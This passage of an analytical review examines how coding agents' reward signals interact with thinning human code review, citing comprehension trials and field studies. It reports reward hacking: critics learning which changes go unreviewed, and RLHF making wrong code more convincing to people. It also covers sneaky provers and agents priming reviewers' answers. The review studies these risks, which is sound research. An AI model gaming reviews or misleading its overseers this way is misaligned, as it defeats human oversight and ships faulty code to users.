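If people review some changes less carefully than others, the critic may learn to predict which changes will go unreviewed. This could explain why unrequested features were associated with slightly better outcomes at OpenHands. Risky actions taken without permission were also associated with a success rate 5 points higher. A user who lets an agent act freely may also merge its changes without reading them. Wang and colleagues don't record whether anyone reviewed the segments, so we can't tell from their data whether this explanation is right. An agent trained against such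 a critic could raise its reward by making the kinds of changes that people tend to accept without careful review.

Estimates differ on how much review agents' code gets. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, while *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12% by February 2026.

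Following the code for longer after the merge would catch some faults that reviewers missed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that modified agents' code, so people do eventually look at much of that code. But whether agents' code outlasted people's depended on how the researchers measured survival. For the agent Devin, the study could have detected a difference in the rate of change only if it was about threefold or more.

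Code that lasts may also take a lot of work to maintain. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrective maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, however, found no sign of extra defect fixes. Some code also lasts because nobody understands it well enough to risk changing it.

A trainer could keep only the survival labels of segments that a person had reviewed. This would restore much of the labels' value as evidence of human judgement, but leave fewer of them. In the data from popular projects, people took part in a recorded review of about 16% of agents' pull requests. If the same share applied to OpenHands, about 850 of its 5,349 survival labels would remain. The invoice fix would keep its survival label of 1, because a maintainer reviewed that line before merging it, though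 without knowing what it does to 0.125.

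## Experiments that test whether people understand the code

To find out what a maintainer knows about a change, researchers have to give people tasks to do with the code, because a merge or a surviving line doesn't show it. The table applies four common tasks to the invoice fix, which rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent.

| Task | Question about the invoice fix | How someone could pass without understanding |
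|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What does 0.125 become? | Guess between 0.12 and 0.13 |
| Find a planted fault | Why is this altered version wrong? | Run the tests and see which one fails |
| Explain the change | Why were the yearly totals too high? | Repeat the pull request's description |
| Modify the code | Can you apply the same rule to refunds? | Copy the line into the refund code |

The same person can pass one task and fail another. The maintainer who believed that 0.125 becomes 0.13 could still copy the rounding line into the refund code correctly. A useful prediction question needs an input for which the likely misunderstanding gives a different answer. An amount of 0.135 becomes 0.14 whether halves round up or to the nearest even cent, so a reader with the wrong rule in mind would still get it right.

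In some experiments, participants judge only whether the code is correct. Their answers are easier to score, but a right answer doesn't show that they understand the code. The invoice maintainer would have got full marks for approving a correct patch.

### What people know about code an agent wrote for them

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

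The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing all of it. Six tested recall, for example by showing two equivalent snippets and asking which one was theirs. The other six asked what a snippet was for, or how changing it would affect the page. Because every student had different code, a language model wrote the questions on the spot. Two people who had not seen the code scored 38% on a set of pilot questions, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away.

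Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is conventionally a large effect. The gap persisted for three of the four question types. The exception was questions about how the page would change if the code changed, which come closest to testing whether students can predict the code's behaviour. The trial is therefore better evidence that agent users don't know what is in their code than that they can't work out what it does.

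Students next had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues think the agent's better starting code made up for the students' weaker understanding, because agent users did worse than chatbot users who had scored the same on the first task. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between randomly assigned groups, because a student who matched the agent's work with only a chatbot was probably a stronger programmer. The analysis adjusts for scores on a 12-question background quiz, which may not capture all of that difference.

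Students' scores also varied with how they reviewed the agent's edits. The six who accepted edits just by sending another prompt averaged 62% on the questions. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot group's average. The seven had also done better on the background quiz, so skill may explain some of the difference.

The participants were students working on a small project, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by the time of publication. The students would never maintain the code, so they had little reason to study it. But other users may also have little reason to read a page's code when they can see that the page works, and several participants said this was why they didn't review it.

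The students knew that they understood less with the agent, and still preferred it. Even those who had used only the chatbot rated their preference for using an agent on future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, and for using the chatbot at 2.7. A reward based on user satisfaction could therefore favour the tool that left people understanding less.

### What professional developers learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn a new tool when AI can write the code. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could produce the full solution on request.

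Participants could not use AI in the quiz that followed, which had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because small syntax errors, which a web search or an AI query easily corrects, would have affected the scores.

The AI group learned less in this trial, averaging 50% while the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

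Scores within the AI group varied widely:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
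| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the participants chose how to use it, and more capable engineers may have asked better questions. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

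Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested knowledge of a library, Trio, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked people about their own programs. Someone can know Trio well without having read a particular file that uses it, or know the file and have only a vague idea of the library. The maintainer in the invoice example lacked a piece of general knowledge, the rule for rounding halves, so Shen and Tamkin's quiz is closer to that case.

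Their quiz came straight after the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also tested 55 students two days later. One question asked them to recall a line of code they had submitted:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a line accurately, same day | 85% | 48% |
| Recalled a line accurately, after 48 hours | 65% | 45% |
| Could not recall any line, same day | 4% | 24% |
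| Could not recall any line, after 48 hours | 4% | 41% |

So the difference lasted at least two days. Time spent with the code may explain part of it, because the students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task. Remembering a line is also a weak test of understanding, since a student can memorise it without knowing what it does.

People's own impressions agree with these results. About 64% of the students who repaired deliberately faulty AI code in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) said they understood code better when they had written it themselves. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they more often lost track of what their code should do when they used AI.

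### Can another developer extend the code?

Most software is used long after its author stops working on it, so it also matters whether other people can work with the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The team registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

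In the first phase of the experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistance had made the code harder to follow, developers who received AI-assisted code should have taken longer or produced worse code than those who received code written without AI.

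Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time or in code quality, which they measured with an automatic score called CodeHealth. A further analysis suggested any benefit from AI was small and highly uncertain. However, AI assistance had cut the median time for the first feature by 30.7%.

This is the largest of the trials described here, and it counts against the view that AI assistance generally leaves code harder to maintain. However, it could have missed a modest difference in how easy the two kinds of code were to extend. Some participants took breaks and estimated their own working time, which adds noise. The developers who used AI in the first phase already liked working with it. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill, but the two groups of first-phase developers may have differed in other ways.

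The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A developer using code completion or a chat window still had to fit the pieces of code together. An agent can write the whole feature, and the trial can't show how that affects maintainability.

This result is consistent with the lower comprehension scores in Balepur and colleagues' trial. Every developer in Borg and colleagues' second phase was new to the code, regardless of who or what had written it, while Balepur and colleagues compared people who had written their code with people who had only supervised an agent. AI could produce code that is just as clear to newcomers but leave a team with nobody who knows the code from writing it. A reward based on newcomers' performance would not measure that loss.

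### Training that makes wrong code look right

These trials held the model fixed and studied its users. Three experiments from 2024, which used models that are now old, examined how training a model affects what people can judge.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train on. People in a pilot study checked programs mostly by running a couple of simple tests, so the researchers imitated this check by giving a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

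Ten students then judged programs from before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to less effort. The model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Students relied on tests instead of following the logic, and the incorrect programs often passed those tests.

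No person's approval entered the training in the programming experiment, although the word "human" in the paper's title can suggest otherwise. The experiment shows that a weak test reward can make faults in code harder for people to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often. Better tests can therefore protect people who read the code as well as those who use it, at least for short algorithmic problems.

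Another part of the study is more relevant to the question raised by Cursor's training, whether rewarding people's approval teaches a model to hide faults. In that part, models answered questions about long texts and were rewarded by critics trained on human judgements. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one critic and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. This is direct evidence that a reward learned from people's judgements can make errors more convincing, though the results might differ for code.

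### Training for a weaker checker

A trainer could instead reward answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to reach the right answer. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

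In their alternative, a large prover model writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier model predicts whether each one is correct. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong ones when its role is "sneaky". The next round's verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it gets practice in spotting subtle errors.

For the helpful role, the reward that worked best was

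$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if it is wrong and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions. In the sneaky role, "correct" and "wrong" change places. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, with invented verifier scores:

| Solution | Verifier's score | $V'$ | Reward |
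|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and implausible | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that is hard to follow gets less reward than a plausible wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because a version that put correctness first trained less well. This reward pushes the prover strongly towards checkable solutions, but it can also discourage it from using a correct method that the verifier can't follow.

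Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human judgements. The prover also became more accurate, but remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. They suggest it might shrink if one model solved the problem freely and another rewrote the solution for readers.

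Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used to train them. When the two were equally large, the prover performed well but people found its solutions hard to check. Methods that use one strong coding agent to judge whether another's work is readable may have the same problem.

Kirchner and colleagues left coding to future work. Their method needs a known right answer for every training problem, and software tests provide one only imperfectly. A software patch is also much longer than a school mathematics solution, and its reader may have to know the rest of the project. Their human trials measured only whether people could tell a solution was right.

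### Helping the reader find faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried to help the person reading the code instead of changing the code itself. Their critic comments on particular lines, as a reviewer would, rather than scoring the code.

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT and describe each one, so that there was a known fault to look for. The contractors were also asked to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. The trained critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the critic's comments to a person's in 63% of cases.

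The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and their reviews included fewer invented bugs than the critic's own. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added comments of their own.

A better review doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer understands more, because someone can keep a correct comment without being able to explain why it is correct. McAleese and colleagues assessed the reviews but didn't test the reviewers' knowledge. The invoice fix has no bugs, so a critic that looks for bugs would have nothing to report about it.

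### The price of rewarding understanding

A trainer could reward understanding directly by asking a person questions about each patch, like those in the first table, and using the person's score as the reward. Balepur and colleagues propose training agents on signals of understanding as well as task completion, but leave this to future work.

For example, a training run of 500 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task, produces 256,000 patches. If reading a patch and answering questions takes 15 minutes, the run needs 64,000 hours of human work, or 32 working years at 2,000 hours a year. The assumed 15 minutes may be too low, because McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code and write comments.

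| Time per patch | Every patch | Working years | A 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 64,000 hours | 32 | 640 hours |
| 50 minutes | about 213,000 hours | 107 | about 2,130 hours |

Testing understanding also takes more people than ordinary review, because someone who has understood one patch for a task already knows the problem and will find the next patch easier. Wen and colleagues avoided this by never showing an evaluator the same problem twice. Doing the same with eight attempts per task would require eight readers, and some would be better programmers than others. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, background skill and the choice of tool together explained about 40% of the variation in comprehension scores.

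These differences between readers would look like differences between patches. Suppose the clearer of two patches raises a reader's score by 5 points on average, while scores vary between readers with a standard deviation of 20 points (both figures are invented). With one reader per patch, the clearer patch would score higher in about 57% of comparisons. Ten readers per patch would raise this to 71%, but the work would grow to 640,000 hours. Adjusting for how well each reader usually does would help if each reads enough patches from other tasks.

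A large company could afford to test only 1% of the patches, which would yield 2,560 scores, or about five per training step. To reward the other 99%, the trainer would need a critic that predicts how well a person would understand each patch, and that prediction would become the new proxy. Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could be unreliable even at predicting test results, though a critic that predicts comprehension might need more or fewer examples.

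The critic might learn to rely on simple features of the code. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better, though this finding is exploratory and comes from 27 students. Some students said comments had shown them where to add a feature, so comments may help people change code they don't fully understand. Robeyns and Aitchison's automatic quality score, by contrast, penalises missing documentation. An agent rewarded for short code with few comments could easily make its code too short and leave out useful comments.

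Even if a person read every patch, an agent could learn to prepare readers for the questions. If trainers often asked for an example output, the agent might add a comment to the invoice fix saying that 0.125 becomes 0.12. The maintainer would then answer that question correctly but might still say that 0.145 becomes 0.15 instead of 0.14.

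## What has happened to software and review where agents write the code

Companies have now used coding agents long enough for researchers to compare the same firms, developers and projects before and after adoption. This evidence comes from real software with real deadlines, which most comprehension experiments lacked. But firms and developers chose when to adopt agents, so researchers have to separate the effect of agents from everything else that changed over the same months.

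A common method for estimating the effect of agents is the staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose pull requests rise by 30% at a firm that adopts agents in May, and by 7% over the same period at firms that haven't adopted them yet. The estimated effect of agents is the difference, 23 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if pull requests would have risen by the same percentage at both kinds of firm without agents.

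### More code, but no clear rise in finished work

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard used this design on records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The records cover 300 million events at more than 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

| Measure | Change after firms adopted agents |
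|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Resolved issues and larger features | no significant change |

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. This suggests that the firms were not putting more work into each issue, which would have hidden a rise in output.

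The finding of no significant change in resolved work does not rule out an increase. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, gives the upper limit as a 12% increase, so a gain of 8% would fit the data.

According to the same article, reviewers sent back 13% of pull requests for changes before agents, and that share rose by 12 points, to 25%, with them. Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, of which reviewers sent back 13 and let 87 through at the first attempt. With agents, the firm opens 123, and reviewers send back about 31 and let 92 through. Pull requests that need another round have more than doubled, but those let through at the first attempt have risen by only 6%. This is a rough picture because it multiplies averages from many firms, and most of the returned changes presumably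 merge in the end. Still, the example suggests how a firm could write much more code without finishing much more work.

Reviewers send back more, and Pipeline Mag attributes this to worse drafts, since the pull requests did not get significantly bigger. But it also cites a junior engineer whose company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. Such a rule raises the number of requested changes even if the code is as good as before. Jellyfish, which has a commercial interest in the subject, said of a preliminary version covering 500 companies that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

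The study also has few firms without agents to compare late adopters with. By its end, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, according to Infobae, and many were still working out how to use them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar drop-off between writing code and releasing it in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Pipeline Mag reports gains of 240%, 80% and 30% from more than 500,000 developers, apparently from another version of the paper.

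According to the first set of figures, a release now takes about 2.2 times as many commits as before. Some of that increase may be only because agents commit their work more often than a person would.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company much more closely, a business that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

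The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they attributed a smaller increase, about 46%, to AI. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

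The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The paper describes this as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After an AI-labelled change merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same margin, which suggests more activity overall without a noticeable shift towards repairs.

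He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that counts of reverts and quick fixes miss many defects and don't measure maintainability. For example, none of these figures would capture a duplicated function that makes a change harder in 2028.

What clearly changed was the review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. Because the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, the percentages hide how the absolute numbers moved:

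| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

These figures are approximate because they combine rounded shares with the growth in volume. People at the company commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

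Among the company's changes that got a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, about 114 at the peak and around 73 in 2026. The delay across all changes fell further than this because more of them went without a commented review. A manager looking only at the overall figure could have wrongly concluded that reviewers had caught up.

One company with generous budgets and many new projects is a favourable case for agents. Adopting AI brought a gain of 44% in repositories created since 2022. The gain was only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older repositories, where maintainers are more likely to be working with code that someone else wrote years ago.

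### Who still reads the changes

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Among pull requests without detectable AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower among pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for most of the gap.

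The same study tracks "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these operators' pull requests. The share was already only about half in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so part of the low figure comes from who these operators are and how their teams treat them rather than from agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is surprising, since newcomers know less about what a change might break.

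At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Review there seems to have declined for everything a developer submitted, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

None of these records show what the reviewers understood. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey that asked them. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so had an interest in the survey finding that review is a problem.

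| Statement | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
| They understand the intent of a change but not every detail | 58% |
| Their organisation relies on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote | 47% |
| They are very confident they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system | 18% |
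| They mostly check that the code runs and passes the tests | 11% |

The 26% excludes respondents who are fairly confident, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of engineers fail to understand AI-generated code. The figures also don't show how well the respondents understood their colleagues' code before.

The 82% and 58% figures are more informative together, because a person can review every change by hand and still know only what each is for, as the maintainer did with the invoice fix. In the controlled trials of comprehension, participants who had used AI usually did worse on tests, but the survey can't measure the size of that effect because it records people's own impressions.

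Few of the organisations could check whether it matters. According to Kerner, 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach users, while 30% said theirs tracks how many tokens the AI uses.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is an extreme case of agents writing code faster than people can read it. A port rewrites software for a new language or system while trying to keep its behaviour the same. This one came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents.

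That is about 48,700 lines a day. To read them all in 12 hours a day, the engineer would have had to read more than one line a second. At 300 lines an hour, a guess at a careful pace, one reading would take about 1,785 hours, or most of a working year. Even if two-thirds of the lines were blank, repetitive or trivial, the rest would take about 595 hours, and there are only 264 hours in the 11 days. So no single person could have reviewed this port in the ordinary sense before it was finished.

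Tests are more useful in a port than in most projects because the old program can supply the right answers, which somebody has to decide for a new feature. If both versions run on the same input, any difference in output is either a fault in the port or a deliberate change. Existing tests that check only external behaviour can be reused, and they may reflect years of human decisions about odd cases.

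But the tests check only the inputs that somebody tried. For example, the old version might accept a web address that ends in a stray space because a developer added a line to handle it after a complaint but never wrote a test for it. If the port leaves out that line, every test still passes. The tests also don't show whether the new code is sensibly structured or whether anyone would know where to look when it fails.

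If the agents kept the old division into files and functions when they ported the code, somebody who knew the old version could find their way around the new one without having read it. They might still miss what is new, such as how the new language handles memory or errors. If a project were written from scratch at the same speed, nobody would have an earlier version to rely on.

### After the merge

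If agents' code is hard to maintain, we would expect developers to rewrite it sooner. GitClear, which analyses code repositories, reported that developers were changing more AI-assisted code within two weeks. In response, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested what it called the "disposable code" hypothesis, that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon modify or delete it. It found that the answer depends on how one measures survival.

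Popescu and colleagues (2026) used about 110,000 pull requests to compare people with five agents, according to Tandemly. They counted how many lines from the first commits of each pull request had survived, changed or disappeared after three days, one week and three weeks, as *Will It Survive?* explains. More of the agents' code changed or disappeared. Three weeks is a short time, however, and the count may include corrections that reviewers asked for before the merge, which would make it partly a measure of effective review.

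A study by Kraishan, also cited in *Will It Survive?*, counted later commits to the most-changed file of each pull request for 90 days. None of the agents had more churn than people, although projects reverted Devin's changes more often. Another study found that fixes followed agents' pull requests within 30 days more often than people's, but only 3.68% of the agents' pull requests had one. The studies measure different things, so their results don't really conflict. Churn can include changes to lines that weren't wrong and miss wrong lines that nobody has changed.

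*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes the overall scope of agents' changes as largely comparable to people's, but it found differences between agents. Claude and Devin changed significantly more lines per pull request than people did, and Copilot changed fewer. The average number of lines changed per pull request across all agents could therefore rise or fall because one agent became more popular.

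The evidence of lasting harm is stronger for whole projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as He and colleagues' company study, followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor. As its full title puts it, adoption increased short-term velocity and long-term complexity. The researchers also ran SonarQube, a static analyser, on adopting projects and counted the new warnings per project per month:

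| Type of warning | Before Cursor | After Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Code hygiene | 6.58 | 22.72 |
| Code complexity | 7.59 | 22.92 |

Warnings rose in 16 of the 20 categories. Most of the new ones concerned style and maintainability, with smaller but noticeable rises in warnings about bad practices and serious bugs. The counts are per month, not per line, so a project that wrote three times as much code of the same quality would get three times as many warnings. Even in that case, the extra warnings may burden maintainers, because the same few people have to look after the codebase.

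### Can anyone tell what caused it?

None of these studies compares agents that differ only in what their developers rewarded, so the field evidence can't show that rewarding agents for passing tests made the software worse, or that rewarding quality would have made it better.

Comparing developers' work before and after a model release can't isolate the effect of the model's reward, because its size, training data and surrounding software change too. Even the effect of the whole model is hard to isolate. He and colleagues looked for jumps in the number of pull requests after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They then repeated the analysis with a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and found an effect just as large. Everyone at the company was using AI more each month, so any date in that period looked like a turning point. The records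 also don't show which model each developer used, and the test measured only the number of pull requests, not their quality.

There are several rival explanations, and most of them would produce the same symptoms.

The simplest problem is volume. A team that merges three times as many changes, each as good as before, gets three times as many faults and has less time to spot them. In the company study, the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice the load.

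None of the field studies compares the effects of different prompts, which could matter a great deal. On SlopCodeBench, changing the prompt made GPT-5.5's code much less eroded. A company whose developers write one-line requests could therefore get much worse code than another company using the same agent.

Company targets are the only explanation that has been partly tested. If developers at the company had only been trying to raise their pull request count, they could have split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The number of pull requests changed little when the target was announced, and rose for each developer when that person began to use AI. The study concludes that AI adoption drove the increase in the number of pull requests. The target could still have made developers less careful with each change, or more willing to approve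 a colleague's, and no measure in the study would cleanly detect either effect.

Weaker review lets through faults that reviewers would once have caught in the pull request, whatever their origin. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* lists weaker review and low-quality training data as possible causes of the extra warnings, and leaves the question to future research. People who adopt agents early may also differ from those who don't, as the fleet operators did in 2024.

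The reward remains a plausible cause, but nobody has measured its effect outside the laboratory. Yao and colleagues isolated that effect for short programs, where training on tests alone made database queries much less secure. It is unknown how much of this carries over to a company with reviewers, style checkers and its own habits. My guess is that volume and thinner review explain more of these studies' findings than the reward does, because both appear directly in the records, but the data are not enough to settle it.

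### How thinner review weakens the labels

Merge and survival labels both lose value as people review less, and the company's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose, as in the OpenHands example, that 80% of changes are good and that reviewers stop half of the bad ones they see, but count only reviewers who comment. The shares with comments come from He and colleagues, and the other figures are invented:

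| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a commented review | 39% | 21% |
| Good changes that merge | 100% | 100% |
| Bad changes that merge | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| All changes that merge | 96% | 98% |
| Gap between good and bad | 19.5 points | 10.5 points |

The gap in the last row is Rad and colleagues' $J$. It falls by almost half, while the merge rate changes by only two points, in what looks like an improvement. If reviewers save their comments for the riskiest changes, the label's $J$ falls less. If they are tired and comment on whatever is easiest to understand, it falls more.

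More code also means more labels, but the extra labels don't make up for the unread changes if those changes have something in common that a critic can learn. Merged changes already show some patterns. Qi and colleagues report that deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged performance fixes (0.26) than in rejected ones (0.15). When they categorised fixes by content, they detected no such difference between merged and rejected ones. A critic might learn to reward deletion whether or not the fix worked.

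This could become a feedback loop in which agents write more, reviewers read less of each change, more bad code merges, and the next agent learns from those merges as if people had approved them. If its code then looks more acceptable at a glance, reviewers may trust it more and read even less. The company study supports only the first part of this loop, and only as a sequence of events at one firm. Nobody has published a training run in which the labels got worse in this way and the agent got worse with them. OpenHands' critic learned from code survival and Cursor rewards its agent for pleasing users, so the kinds of training signal that could create this loop are already in use, but neither has reported such a decline.

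At Chen and Stratton's firms, however, reviewers requested more changes, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. More objections should make for better labels, but AI tools wrote 23% of the review comments there in March 2026, according to Infobae. If the 35% rise includes those comments, the number of human comments per pull request hardly rose, since 1.35 × 0.77 is about 1.04. AI comments don't explain the rise in requested changes as easily, and at firms with stricter approval rules, a merge may now be a stronger signal than it was.

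Where an AI reviewer does most of the checking, a trainer who counts a merge as a person's approval would be teaching the agent to satisfy another model, possibly a copy of itself. The project's history would look the same whether a person or a model had done most of the checking.

The amount of human judgement available for labels has not grown with the amount of code. At the company, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after agents began writing most of the code, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.
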